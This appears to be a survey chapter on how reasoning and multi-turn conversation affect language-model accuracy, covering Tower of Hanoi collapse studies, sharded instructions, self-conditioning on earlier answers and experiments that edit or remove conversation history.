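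*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, asked reasoning models for the complete list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi in one reply of up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at about eight. With more disks, every model's accuracy collapsed to near zero. The researchers concluded that the models had hit a limit in their reasoning. They noted that the models reasoned less as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, even with tokens left, and that including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

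However, the scoring alone would make accuracy fall steeply. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time, with eight disks 8% of the time, and with ten disks almost never.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the format in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. Its first version claimed that the solutions would not fit in the token limit, but this was based on a misreading of what the models had to write. At the corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution would fit, yet most models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to cut their answers short, and cited a replication in which a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making its list too long.

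Lawsen also asked several models, in only a few trials, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. This shows that they could produce the algorithm, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves themselves, as Apple's format required.

Lawsen also objected that Apple's test on a second puzzle, River Crossing, included cases with no solution. This was clearly right, since the puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. When Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) used only solvable cases in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four.

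Sinha and colleagues offer a third interpretation, that the models have the right plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves, but eventually make a mistake in carrying it out. This would explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help. However, a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks up, in ten trials per size, which suggests that the length of the reply was not the main obstacle. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks up, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

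In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, work on the Tower of Hanoi by moving one disk at a time with a tool. The software blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each move. The models' accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often went in loops. Each result comes from a single run.

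Meyerson and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, make one move at a time. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, making 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each call contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system repeated each step until one answer led by three votes, and discarded replies that were badly formatted or too long. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move, requiring a three-vote lead raises the calculated chance of an error-free run from practically zero to 99.9%.

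Shorter replies alone therefore didn't remove the collapse, but isolated steps with voting did. The isolation probably contributed along with the voting. Pushkin and Abbé put the strategy in every prompt and compared three formats without voting: the whole solution in one reply, restarts from the latest position, and one isolated call per move. The isolated calls generally did best, but on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, restarts worked better for GPT-5.2 at the larger sizes.

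### When stages lower accuracy

Isolating each step can prevent a model from correcting earlier mistakes. This happened in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy for the models, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. It typically dropped one piece from a long row of the same colour when it wrote out the new position. The next call received only that position, so the model could not recover the missing piece.

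Voting helped little because the model kept making the same mistake. On a version with 168 moves, o4-mini never succeeded with isolated steps and succeeded 16% of the time with voting. Pushkin and Abbé raised this to 56% by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. They also counted predictions that started from the position one move earlier, where the same step was sometimes easier. Their method used about 5.6 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.3 million for voting alone.

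Early commitment also occurs in question answering. Astaraki and colleagues found runs in which the model picked an irrelevant fact and based its later searches on it. A protocol with fixed stages therefore needs a way to undo an earlier choice, such as MeMo's rule for switching to another person.

A stage can also be wrong for the task, as MeMo's identification stage was for questions about the plots of novels. More detailed stages aren't necessarily better either. *One More Question is Enough* (2025) trained a model to write sub-questions for specialist quantitative problems and found that one well-chosen question could work better than several detailed steps of guidance.

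The hardest problem for an evaluator is that breaking a question into stages can give away the solution method. Someone new to the northernmost-capital question has to work out that it requires a list of countries, then a list of capitals, then a comparison. Madhwal and colleagues supplied this plan to the model. They argue correctly that the plan adds no facts, but planning is part of what a multi-step question tests. A score obtained with the plan measures whether the model can carry out the steps it has been given.

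Qwen2.5-72B scored 29.3 points higher on Bamboogle when it was asked the sub-questions separately than when it was asked the question directly. Giving it the plan in a single prompt raised its score by 26.8 points, so asking the sub-questions separately added only 2.5. The single prompt also included worked examples that the direct prompt lacked, so the 26.8-point gain isn't due to the plan alone. Across the six smaller models, average scores were slightly lower with separate calls than with the single prompt.

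The same caution applies to the million-move result, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy so that they could test execution separately from planning. Quek and colleagues built a more general hint into MeMo, that the questioner should first identify the person or thing.

An evaluator can measure the value of such hints by also giving the model the same instructions and examples in a single prompt, without stages. Any gain in accuracy over the plain question comes from the hints, and any further gain in the staged version comes from the stages. If the model writes its own plan, the evaluator provides no hints, and planning errors count against the model as they would in ordinary use.

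## Giving the task in pieces over several turns

Staged protocols split a task into questions that each make sense alone. Chatbot users often start instead with an incomplete request and add the missing details over the next few messages, so the model has to combine the messages to work out the task.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same benchmark tasks, given either whole or in pieces over several turns. Scores fell by 39% on average when the information arrived gradually. Several later studies reuse the paper's tasks or design.

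### Cutting an instruction into shards

The researchers call each piece of an instruction a shard. The first version of their paper (2025) includes an arithmetic problem about a boy, Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The question is how long he needs to have 60. In pieces, the problem becomes five messages:

- How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
- The fight is with his sister.
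- He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
- He needs 60.
- Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

A model that answers after the fourth message will probably give three hours as the answer. The last message changes the correct answer to five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, leaving Jay a gain of only 12.

Sharding takes four steps. A language model first divides the instruction into segments that don't overlap, and the researchers drop any instruction with fewer than three segments. The model then rewrites the segments as conversational messages, called shards, with the overall aim first and the rest worded so that they work in any order. To check that no information was lost, the researchers run the original instruction ten times, the shards joined into one prompt ten times, and the joined shards in shuffled order ten times. They keep the instruction only if both joined versions score at least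 80% of the original's score. Finally, they read and edit every set of shards by hand. Preparing 100 instructions takes about three hours of manual work.

### How the conversation runs

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It is given all the shards and the conversation so far, and at each turn it reveals at most one shard, choosing the one that fits best and rewording it lightly. For example, if the model under test asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulated user can answer that question next.

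A second GPT-4o-mini prompt sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer. If the reply attempts an answer, the software extracts and grades it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards (pieces of the task) run out, and it receives the score of its best attempt.

Laban and colleagues compare five conditions:

- FULL: the original instruction in one message.
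- CONCAT: all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- SHARDED: the gradual conversation just described.
- RECAP: a SHARDED conversation plus one last message, which tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong and lists every shard.
- SNOWBALL: a conversation in which each message adds one shard and repeats all the earlier ones.

CONCAT uses the same reworded text as SHARDED but gives it to the model all at once. A drop in score from FULL to CONCAT therefore comes from the rewording, and a further drop from CONCAT to SHARDED comes from the gradual delivery.

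### Average, aptitude and unreliability

The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, at a temperature of 1. From the scores S₁ to S_N, each between 0 and 100, they calculate three measures:

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i,\qquad A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

P is the model's average performance, A (aptitude) is its performance in its best runs, and U (unreliability) is the gap between its best and worst runs.

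Suppose ten runs of one instruction score 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90. The average, P, is 60. The aptitude is the 90th percentile, which is 90. The 10th percentile is 20, so the unreliability, the difference between the two percentiles, is 70.

The last two measures are much coarser when an answer can only be right or wrong, because every score is 0 or 100. A model that gets two out of ten runs right and a model that gets eight right both have an aptitude and an unreliability of 100. If a model drops from ten correct runs to two, its aptitude stays at 100 and the entire loss counts as unreliability.

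### The results

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing calls to software tools ("Actions"), solving school arithmetic problems, describing a table in a sentence, and summarising a set of documents with citations. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions. The main experiment used more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

The table averages the published scores over all 15 models, or 13 for summaries, which were too long for two of them.

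| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Actions | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Arithmetic | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table descriptions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Strong models lost about as much as weak ones. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39% of their scores on average, so thinking at length before each reply didn't prevent the drop.

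CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording can't be the main cause of the drop. It does contribute on some tasks, such as Python, where 6.5 of the 21.4 points lost were already missing in the CONCAT condition. The 95.1% is also partly a result of the sharding process, because the researchers had discarded instructions that lost more than a fifth of their score through rewording.

The paper's introduction gives a different figure, a fall from 90% to 65%. That is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score, so the difference between points and percentages explains only part of the mismatch with 39%. The researchers got the 39% by dividing each SHARDED score by the matching FULL score and averaging the ratios, which gives low-scoring tasks equal weight. Summaries, for example, lost only 8 points, but that is more than a third of their score. The detailed results support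 the 39% but not the fall from 90% to 65%. The four right-or-wrong tasks average 84% in FULL and 49% in SHARDED, and no task averages as much as 65% in SHARDED.

Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving an average gap of 50 points between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lose reliability, not ability. On right-or-wrong tasks, the measures are biased toward that conclusion, because even a steep fall in the success rate leaves aptitude unchanged. The figures do show that a model can often still solve a task it gets in pieces, but much less dependably.

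### Which parts of the conversation matter

The researchers split 31 instructions into one to eight pieces to find out how finely a task must be divided before accuracy suffers. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with the whole instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. More than half of the increase came with the first split. The researchers chose only instructions that could be split into eight pieces, so these were more complex than average.

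Spreading a task over several turns does not always lower accuracy. When Laban and colleagues gave two models a German document to translate, two sentences at a time, both did at least as well as when given the whole text at once. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

Earlier turns can still affect the reply somewhat when the last request is complete. Graf and colleagues also compared each model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request alone. The conversational replies won 40.2% of comparisons for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B, where 50% would mean the model did equally well both ways. These figures again measure preference rather than accuracy.

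Lowering the temperature reduced GPT-4o's unreliability proportionally far less over several turns (SHARDED) than in a single turn (FULL). At temperature 1, its unreliability was 17.8 points in FULL and 41.0 in SHARDED. With both GPT-4o and the simulated user set to temperature 0, it was 2.8 in FULL and 29.7 in SHARDED. Commercial models don't always return the same text even at temperature 0, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

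Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for causes and propose four:

- Models answer too early. On Python and arithmetic, conversations with a first attempt in the opening fifth averaged 30.9%, against 64.4% when it came in the final fifth.
- They build on their earlier wrong answers. The last attempts in a conversation were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the whole instruction, and even correct Python programs were 27% longer.
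- They neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% to those from the second or third.
- They write too much. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the longest replies scored lower than those with the shortest.

All four are correlations. The first may also be partly built into the method, because a conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, which makes a correct first attempt always the last turn. If the researchers counted only the turns that took place, such conversations would automatically land in the final fifth. (The next section covers experiments that remove or replace a model's earlier answers.)

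### Three objections

The study's most obvious weakness is its simulated user, which always reveals all the information eventually, never abandons the conversation and rarely corrects the model. A later section considers how simulated users differ from people. The simulated user's outright mistakes are too rare to explain the results. The researchers inspected 200 conversations by hand and judged that simulation errors had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

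Another objection is that nobody told the models that more information was coming. Laban and colleagues left this out deliberately, because a real system doesn't know in advance how a conversation will develop. They also tried adding a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions to tell it that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask questions. Its average score on four tasks rose only from 59.1% to 60.2%, with a gain of 7 points on Python and a loss of 6 on Actions. One sentence tested on one model is limited evidence, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tried stronger measures on five smaller models. They either told the models to wait until they had all the information or used a second check to block early answers. The effects ranged from small gains to losses.

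The scoring rule, by contrast, understates the drop in accuracy. In SHARDED, the model can attempt an answer at every turn and gets credit for its best one, while in FULL it gets only one attempt. A lucky guess at the second turn counts as a success even though the user hasn't finished explaining the task. For a fair comparison, an evaluator would have to score only the last answer, as two studies from 2026 did.

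### Newer models

The original experiment tested models from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, repeated the comparison on 414 of the same tasks, scoring only the final answer. Average accuracy across eight models fell from 91.7% in a single turn to 55.4% over several turns, a relative loss of 40%. The table shows results for three of the newer models, with the single-turn score first.

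| Model | Python functions | Arithmetic | Actions | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 76.7 | 86.5 → 41.3 | 94.4 → 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.0 → 88.0 | 95.1 → 65.0 | 95.2 → 51.0 | 94.4 → 42.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0 → 95.0 | 98.1 → 56.3 | 94.2 → 37.5 | 92.5 → 36.4 |

The fall has nearly disappeared in programming for two of the three, possibly because developers now train models heavily on long coding sessions. The other columns look as bad as in 2025, but the last two contain odd results. On database queries, five of the eight models, from the mid-sized Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, got 45 or 46 of the 107 questions right. On Actions, Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, had the highest score in conversation, 55.8%. A shared obstacle, such as the form in which models write their answers late in a conversation, seems a more likely explanation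 than each model's skill at combining messages. If skill determined the scores, they should differ more and the stronger models should lead.

*Found in Conversation* gives evidence of such an obstacle on Actions. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained Microsoft's Phi-4 on arithmetic problems told in pieces, then briefly trained it on the answer format for Actions. Its score on Actions in conversation rose from 29.9% to 89.0%, above the 74.5% it had scored before any training when given the whole instruction at once. The researchers attribute the gain beyond the single-turn score to the format, because the marking program had been rejecting some correct answers that broke its strict rules.

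Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found much smaller losses from giving a task gradually. Their user messages came from templates. The first message stated the aim and at least one detail, and two later messages added the rest. GPT 5.5 went from 99.0% to 96.0% on arithmetic, from 80% to 76% on database queries and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. The loss was large only on document search, where accuracy fell from 65% to 46%. The last three benchmarks had 50 to 100 tasks each, so the drop in software repairs is a difference of three tasks.

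Both studies took their arithmetic problems from GSM8K, but giving the problem in pieces lowered the accuracy of GPT 5.5 by 3 points and that of Claude Sonnet 5 by 30. The studies used different protocols as well as different models. Chen, Chen and colleagues split each problem into the smallest pieces they could, began with little more than the goal, and had a language model play a terse user. Running one model through both sets of conversations would show how much of the gap comes from the model.

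### When the user changes the task

A user may also correct a detail or move on to something else. Tack and colleagues built such conversations by placing an ordinary benchmark task at the last turn, so that the original marking still applied, and then writing a history that led up to it. In that history, the user might give a wrong value and correct it later, or finish a related task before turning to this one.

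The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy when each kind of change occurs twice.

| Conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| Details added | 96.0 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| Details corrected | 97.0 | 77.0 | 90.0 |
| Switch to another task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 |

Switching tasks caused most of the accuracy loss on arithmetic and database queries. The fall from 99.0% to 80.5% is therefore mainly due to moving between tasks, not to receiving one task in pieces. When the researchers asked the older GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after the user added two details but 82% of the time after the user switched tasks twice.

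The limit on tool calls distorted some of the software results. GPT 5.1 scored 72% when given the whole task at once and 0% with all three kinds of change, because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 76% both ways, but the researchers had raised its limit to 200 calls. Differences between the two models' scores on this benchmark therefore reflect their tool-call limits as well as their ability to follow the user.

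Chen, Chen and colleagues tested a subtler change, in which the user proposes altering a detail and then accepts or rejects the proposal. In one conversation, a worker earns $0.80 per task, and the user proposes $0.90 and then withdraws the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 in its calculation. Across the eight models, accuracy was 55.4% without interruption, 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one. Two harmless questions about the same detail also lowered accuracy, to 51.0%, so more than half of the loss after a rejection may come from the longer conversation alone. A proposal and its rejection also lowered accuracy when both came at the end of a single message, from 91.7% to 84.2%.

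### Searching with part of a question

In a system that retrieves documents, giving a question in pieces affects the search as well as the answer. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into pieces. Each question linked several facts, and some of the questions came from MuSiQue. Handa and Azad tested ten models, both with seven retrieval methods and without documents, in 1.5 million conversations. The software searched again at every turn, using all the user's messages so far. Answers were scored by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer.

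With retrieval, scores fell by 5.1 points on average, or 11.7%. Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 points to 19.7. When the software searched using only the latest message, the average drop was 7.1 points.

The CONCAT results here differ from those in the original experiment. The word-matching method BM25 lost 11.7 points through rewording alone, then regained 5.2 in the full conversation because the repeated searches found documents that the single search had missed. HippoRAG 2, the best system with whole questions, lost 7.1 points through rewording and almost nothing more through gradual delivery. Its predecessor, HippoRAG, lost less through rewording (1.4 points) than through gradual delivery (3.4 points). HippoRAG uses a language model to pick out the names in a query before searching, which probably makes the exact wording less important.

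Handa and Azad found that the gradual conversation scored 11.6 points lower even in cases where both versions had retrieved all the supporting passages.

### Restating the task

If scattered information is the problem, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tested this with RECAP and SNOWBALL on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
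| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

RECAP recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, and SNOWBALL recovered less than a fifth. In RECAP's last turn, the model has the same list of requirements as in CONCAT, plus another chance to answer and the information that its earlier attempts were wrong. It still scored 14 points lower than in CONCAT, so the conversation before the list must have lowered its score. RECAP is hard to use in practice because a chatbot can't predict which message will be the last. The researchers therefore advise users to collect their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

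In Handa and Azad's experiments, restating the clues restored single-turn accuracy for retrieval methods that first extract names or keywords, but recovered only part of the loss for other methods. Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a correct summary of the user's current request at every turn. This raised accuracy on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%, still 5 points below the single-turn score. The researchers took the summary from their records, whereas a product would have to work it out from the conversation.

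### Training against the loss

Chen, Wu and Leskovec observed that the same model can solve the problem when it gets everything at once, so they used it as its own teacher. They first trained models to wait or ask for the missing detail instead of guessing. They then trained the model so that the word-by-word probabilities of its answer at the end of a conversation moved closer to those it produced when it had the whole problem in one message.

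The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on arithmetic problems given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% it originally scored with the pieces joined into one prompt. Learning to wait raised it only to 55.6%, because the model then tended to keep waiting after it had all the pieces. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reached 92% to 100% of the original single-turn accuracy, but the smallest model's accuracy on the joined pieces fell by 7.6 points.

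These gains show that much of the loss on arithmetic was not caused by a lack of ability. But they may overstate how well the models would do with real users, because the training conversations and the roughly 100 test problems came from the same benchmark and sharding process.

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method but removed the model's earlier replies from the history given to the teacher copy. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over four tasks rose from 52.8% to 66.1% in multi-turn conversations, while its single-turn accuracy on each task changed by at most 2.3 points.

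Chen, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to changed requests by giving the teacher copy only the version of the task that the user settled on. The average for four models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. But on rejected changes, the method scored 38.6%, no better than the 39.1% from ordinary training on correct answers.

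## Letting the model see its earlier answers

In Laban and colleagues' experiments, restating the whole task at the end of a conversation did not fully restore GPT-4o's accuracy, possibly because its earlier wrong attempts were still in the conversation. Chat software normally keeps a model's earlier answers in the history, but anyone running a multi-turn test can leave them out.

### How an earlier answer affects the next one

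A language model calculates each word of its reply from all the text in its context, including its earlier answers. Suppose it has answered "three hours" to the snowball problem and is then told that the snowballs melt. It may treat the earlier answer as evidence about the solution and adjust it instead of working the problem out again. It may also copy the earlier answer's form, for example by giving a bare number without any working. And models are less likely to abandon an answer when they can see that they gave it.

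*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) showed how readily a model treats its earlier output as correct. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time, numbering each one, and never miscounted in 20 runs. When Serval changed one number in the conversation history to be 10 too high, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps every time.

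Imitation is easiest to see when the earlier answers contain no information about the new question. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng et al., 2024) had models classify documents after a history of other documents with labels. GPT-4 got 93% right with no history and 98% when the labels in the history were correct. When the labels were random, its accuracy at the tenth turn was 82%. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, got 75% with no history, 81% with correct labels and 28% with random ones.

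A pattern in the history can also outweigh an instruction. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models working as agents often repeated a failed tool call that was still visible in the history, and telling them not to didn't help. When the software replaced the call with a description of what had gone wrong, they stopped repeating it.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) measured how often a model changed its first answer after receiving advice. The rate was 33.2% when the model couldn't see that answer and 17.2% when it could.

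### A running sum over 100 turns

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

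Long runs would fail even with a constant error rate, so the researchers measured each turn separately. Their turn accuracy counts a reply as right if it adds the correct number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the true total is 40 but the history has 50, and the next word is worth 7, 57 counts as right. Turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on.

A model's accuracy could fall over many turns because the context grows longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, any drop since the first turn must come from length. Raising the share of wrong answers leaves the length about the same, so any further drop comes from the mistakes. They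 found both effects, and call the effect of the mistakes self-conditioning.

Larger models lost much less accuracy as the history grew longer. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100. But planted mistakes lowered their accuracy too, possibly because larger models are better at continuing patterns in their context, including patterns of mistakes.

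Thinking mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. When they reasoned before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Training by reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent. (The next section covers that choice.)

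Showing only the most recent turns also helped models that don't reason first. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it saw fewer old turns, but this works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn had mixed results, partly because the checks filled the context.

Self-conditioning is different from carrying a wrong value forward. Serval's model carried the planted error through the count but still added one each time, so all of those later steps would be correct when measured by turn accuracy. Scoring only the final answer can't separate the two problems.

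Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These figures are rough because the researchers looked for descriptions of repeated mistakes and did not rerun the tasks with the mistakes removed.

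### Planting a wrong answer to the same question

The planted totals in the running-sum task were answers to earlier questions. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers to the question the model was about to receive. In the conversation history, a user asks the question and the assistant answers it wrongly, up to ten times, and the user never objects. Then the user asks again. In another version, there is no such history and the user suggests the wrong answer.

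GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on 43 problems about shapes. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer came from the assistant and 39% when it came from the user. On programming problems, the falls were 36% and 45%. Each model's programming test consisted of 50 problems that it had failed at its first attempt, so the programming figures apply only to problems that were hard for that model.

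Repeating a planted mistake lowered accuracy further. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, one planted mistake lowered the accuracy of three small open models by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The models' wrong answers were mostly copies of the planted mistake. On GPQA-Diamond, after ten planted mistakes, 75% to 99% of the wrong answers from seven small models matched the planted one. If the models had picked at random among the three wrong options, about 33% would have matched.

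A model could answer a question reliably when asked it alone and still get it wrong when its history contained planted mistakes. Nam and colleagues asked each of 50 questions 50 times without planted mistakes, then compared the success rates with those from runs that had them. The correlation was weak, and it generally weakened further with more repetitions. The planted mistakes were chosen at random from the options, so they weren't necessarily ones the model was inclined to make.

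The models' answers also became more uniform. After ten planted answers, Gemma 2 9B chose the same option in nearly all 50 attempts at a question. An evaluator who treats agreement between runs as a sign of reliability would be misled here.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it replies, and it also lost accuracy on the shape problems, so thinking mode doesn't always protect accuracy the way Sinha and colleagues found. Nam and colleagues limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens, which may have been too few. A ready-made answer to the current question may also be harder to ignore than a wrong total from an earlier turn.

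Few users would ask the same question five times without commenting on the answers, so the experiment measures how strongly a bad history can influence a model, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Telling a model to ignore the conversation history doesn't always help. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) asked three small models questions they had previously answered correctly, with an instruction to disregard any earlier claims. One model answered 41 of 46 questions correctly without the earlier conversation, but only 16 with all of it included. The other two each answered two fewer questions correctly with the conversation included, out of 34 and 31.

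### Leaving the answers out

An evaluator could avoid these problems by removing the model's answers from the history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. They compared the full history with four shorter versions:

- all the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each earlier answer;
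- only the last exchange between user and assistant;
- all the user's messages, with a placeholder instead of each answer;
- nothing except the current message.

Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote a reply under each condition, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. For three of the four models, summaries and the last exchange each gave about the same quality as the full history, often with about an eighth of the context. Placeholders matched the full history for only one model, and the current message alone didn't match it for any. The standard for a match was generous, since Huang and colleagues accepted a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals. GPT-5 also judged the quality of the replies, not their accuracy on checkable answers.

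Much of the conversation history was unnecessary, partly because many user messages didn't depend on it. After the first round, 36.4% of user messages were new requests that made sense on their own. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as a request for Python instead of Java, and 33.1% were follow-ups without concrete feedback.

Removing earlier answers made replies worse when the user referred to those answers. One user asked for references and then complained that "the second one is not working", which a model can't interpret without seeing the list. On follow-ups, GPT-5.2's replies won only about 30% of comparisons when placeholders replaced the earlier answers.

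Keeping the answers also had a drawback that Huang and colleagues call context pollution, in which an error or habit from an earlier answer spreads to later ones. In one conversation, the model had written code to plot data with UMAP, and the user then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. An automated check found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%).

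The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and the carried-over mistakes disappeared in every case they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over a mistake from an answer it can no longer see.

To test answers that can be checked, Huang and colleagues used Laban and colleagues' 103 arithmetic problems, which are given to the model in pieces. Removing the model's earlier answers recovered part of the accuracy lost in conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* extended this test to five models and all six of Laban and colleagues' tasks. The researchers replaced every answer before the last with the word "Acknowledged", sent the same user messages again, and had the model write a new final answer.

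The average score rose by only 2.7 points because large gains and losses mostly cancelled out. The score rose by 22 points on Actions but fell by 13 on Python functions, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points on average across the tasks. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since repeating the same edit sometimes produced a different effect, even at temperature 0.

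The gains did not come from shortening the history. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the model's earlier answers with a single word raised scores by 6.9 points, and repeating that word to match the original length raised them by 6.8.

The researchers also replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-turn version. On average, 32% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 58% made no difference and 11% hurt. Replacing a recent answer was about as likely to help as replacing an older one, so dropping the oldest answers would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

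### Whose answers the history contains

When a model sees its own earlier answers, its score reflects how its mistakes affect later answers, as in actual use. When the history instead contains good answers from a person or a stronger model, the score measures how well the model handles the next turn when the conversation has gone well so far. Planting mistakes in the history tests how sensitive the model is to a particular kind of error.

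Whether a model sees its own earlier answers or better ones can change how far apart models appear. Kwan and colleagues tested whether models could keep following an instruction from the first turn, and scored them out of 10. With their own answers in the history, four open models scored between 3.2 and 5.3. With GPT-4 answers that people had checked, the same models scored between 7.0 and 7.3. The better answers prevented earlier mistakes from spreading, but they also gave the models examples to follow, so the test no longer measured whether a model could keep following the instruction without help.

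Changing whose answers appear in the history can also reverse a result. Huang and colleagues' main experiment used the answers already in the conversation logs, many of them from GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better with these answers in the history than with placeholders. When the researchers used each model's own answers instead, both did better with placeholders. The logged answers were probably better than the two small models' own, and so more useful to keep.

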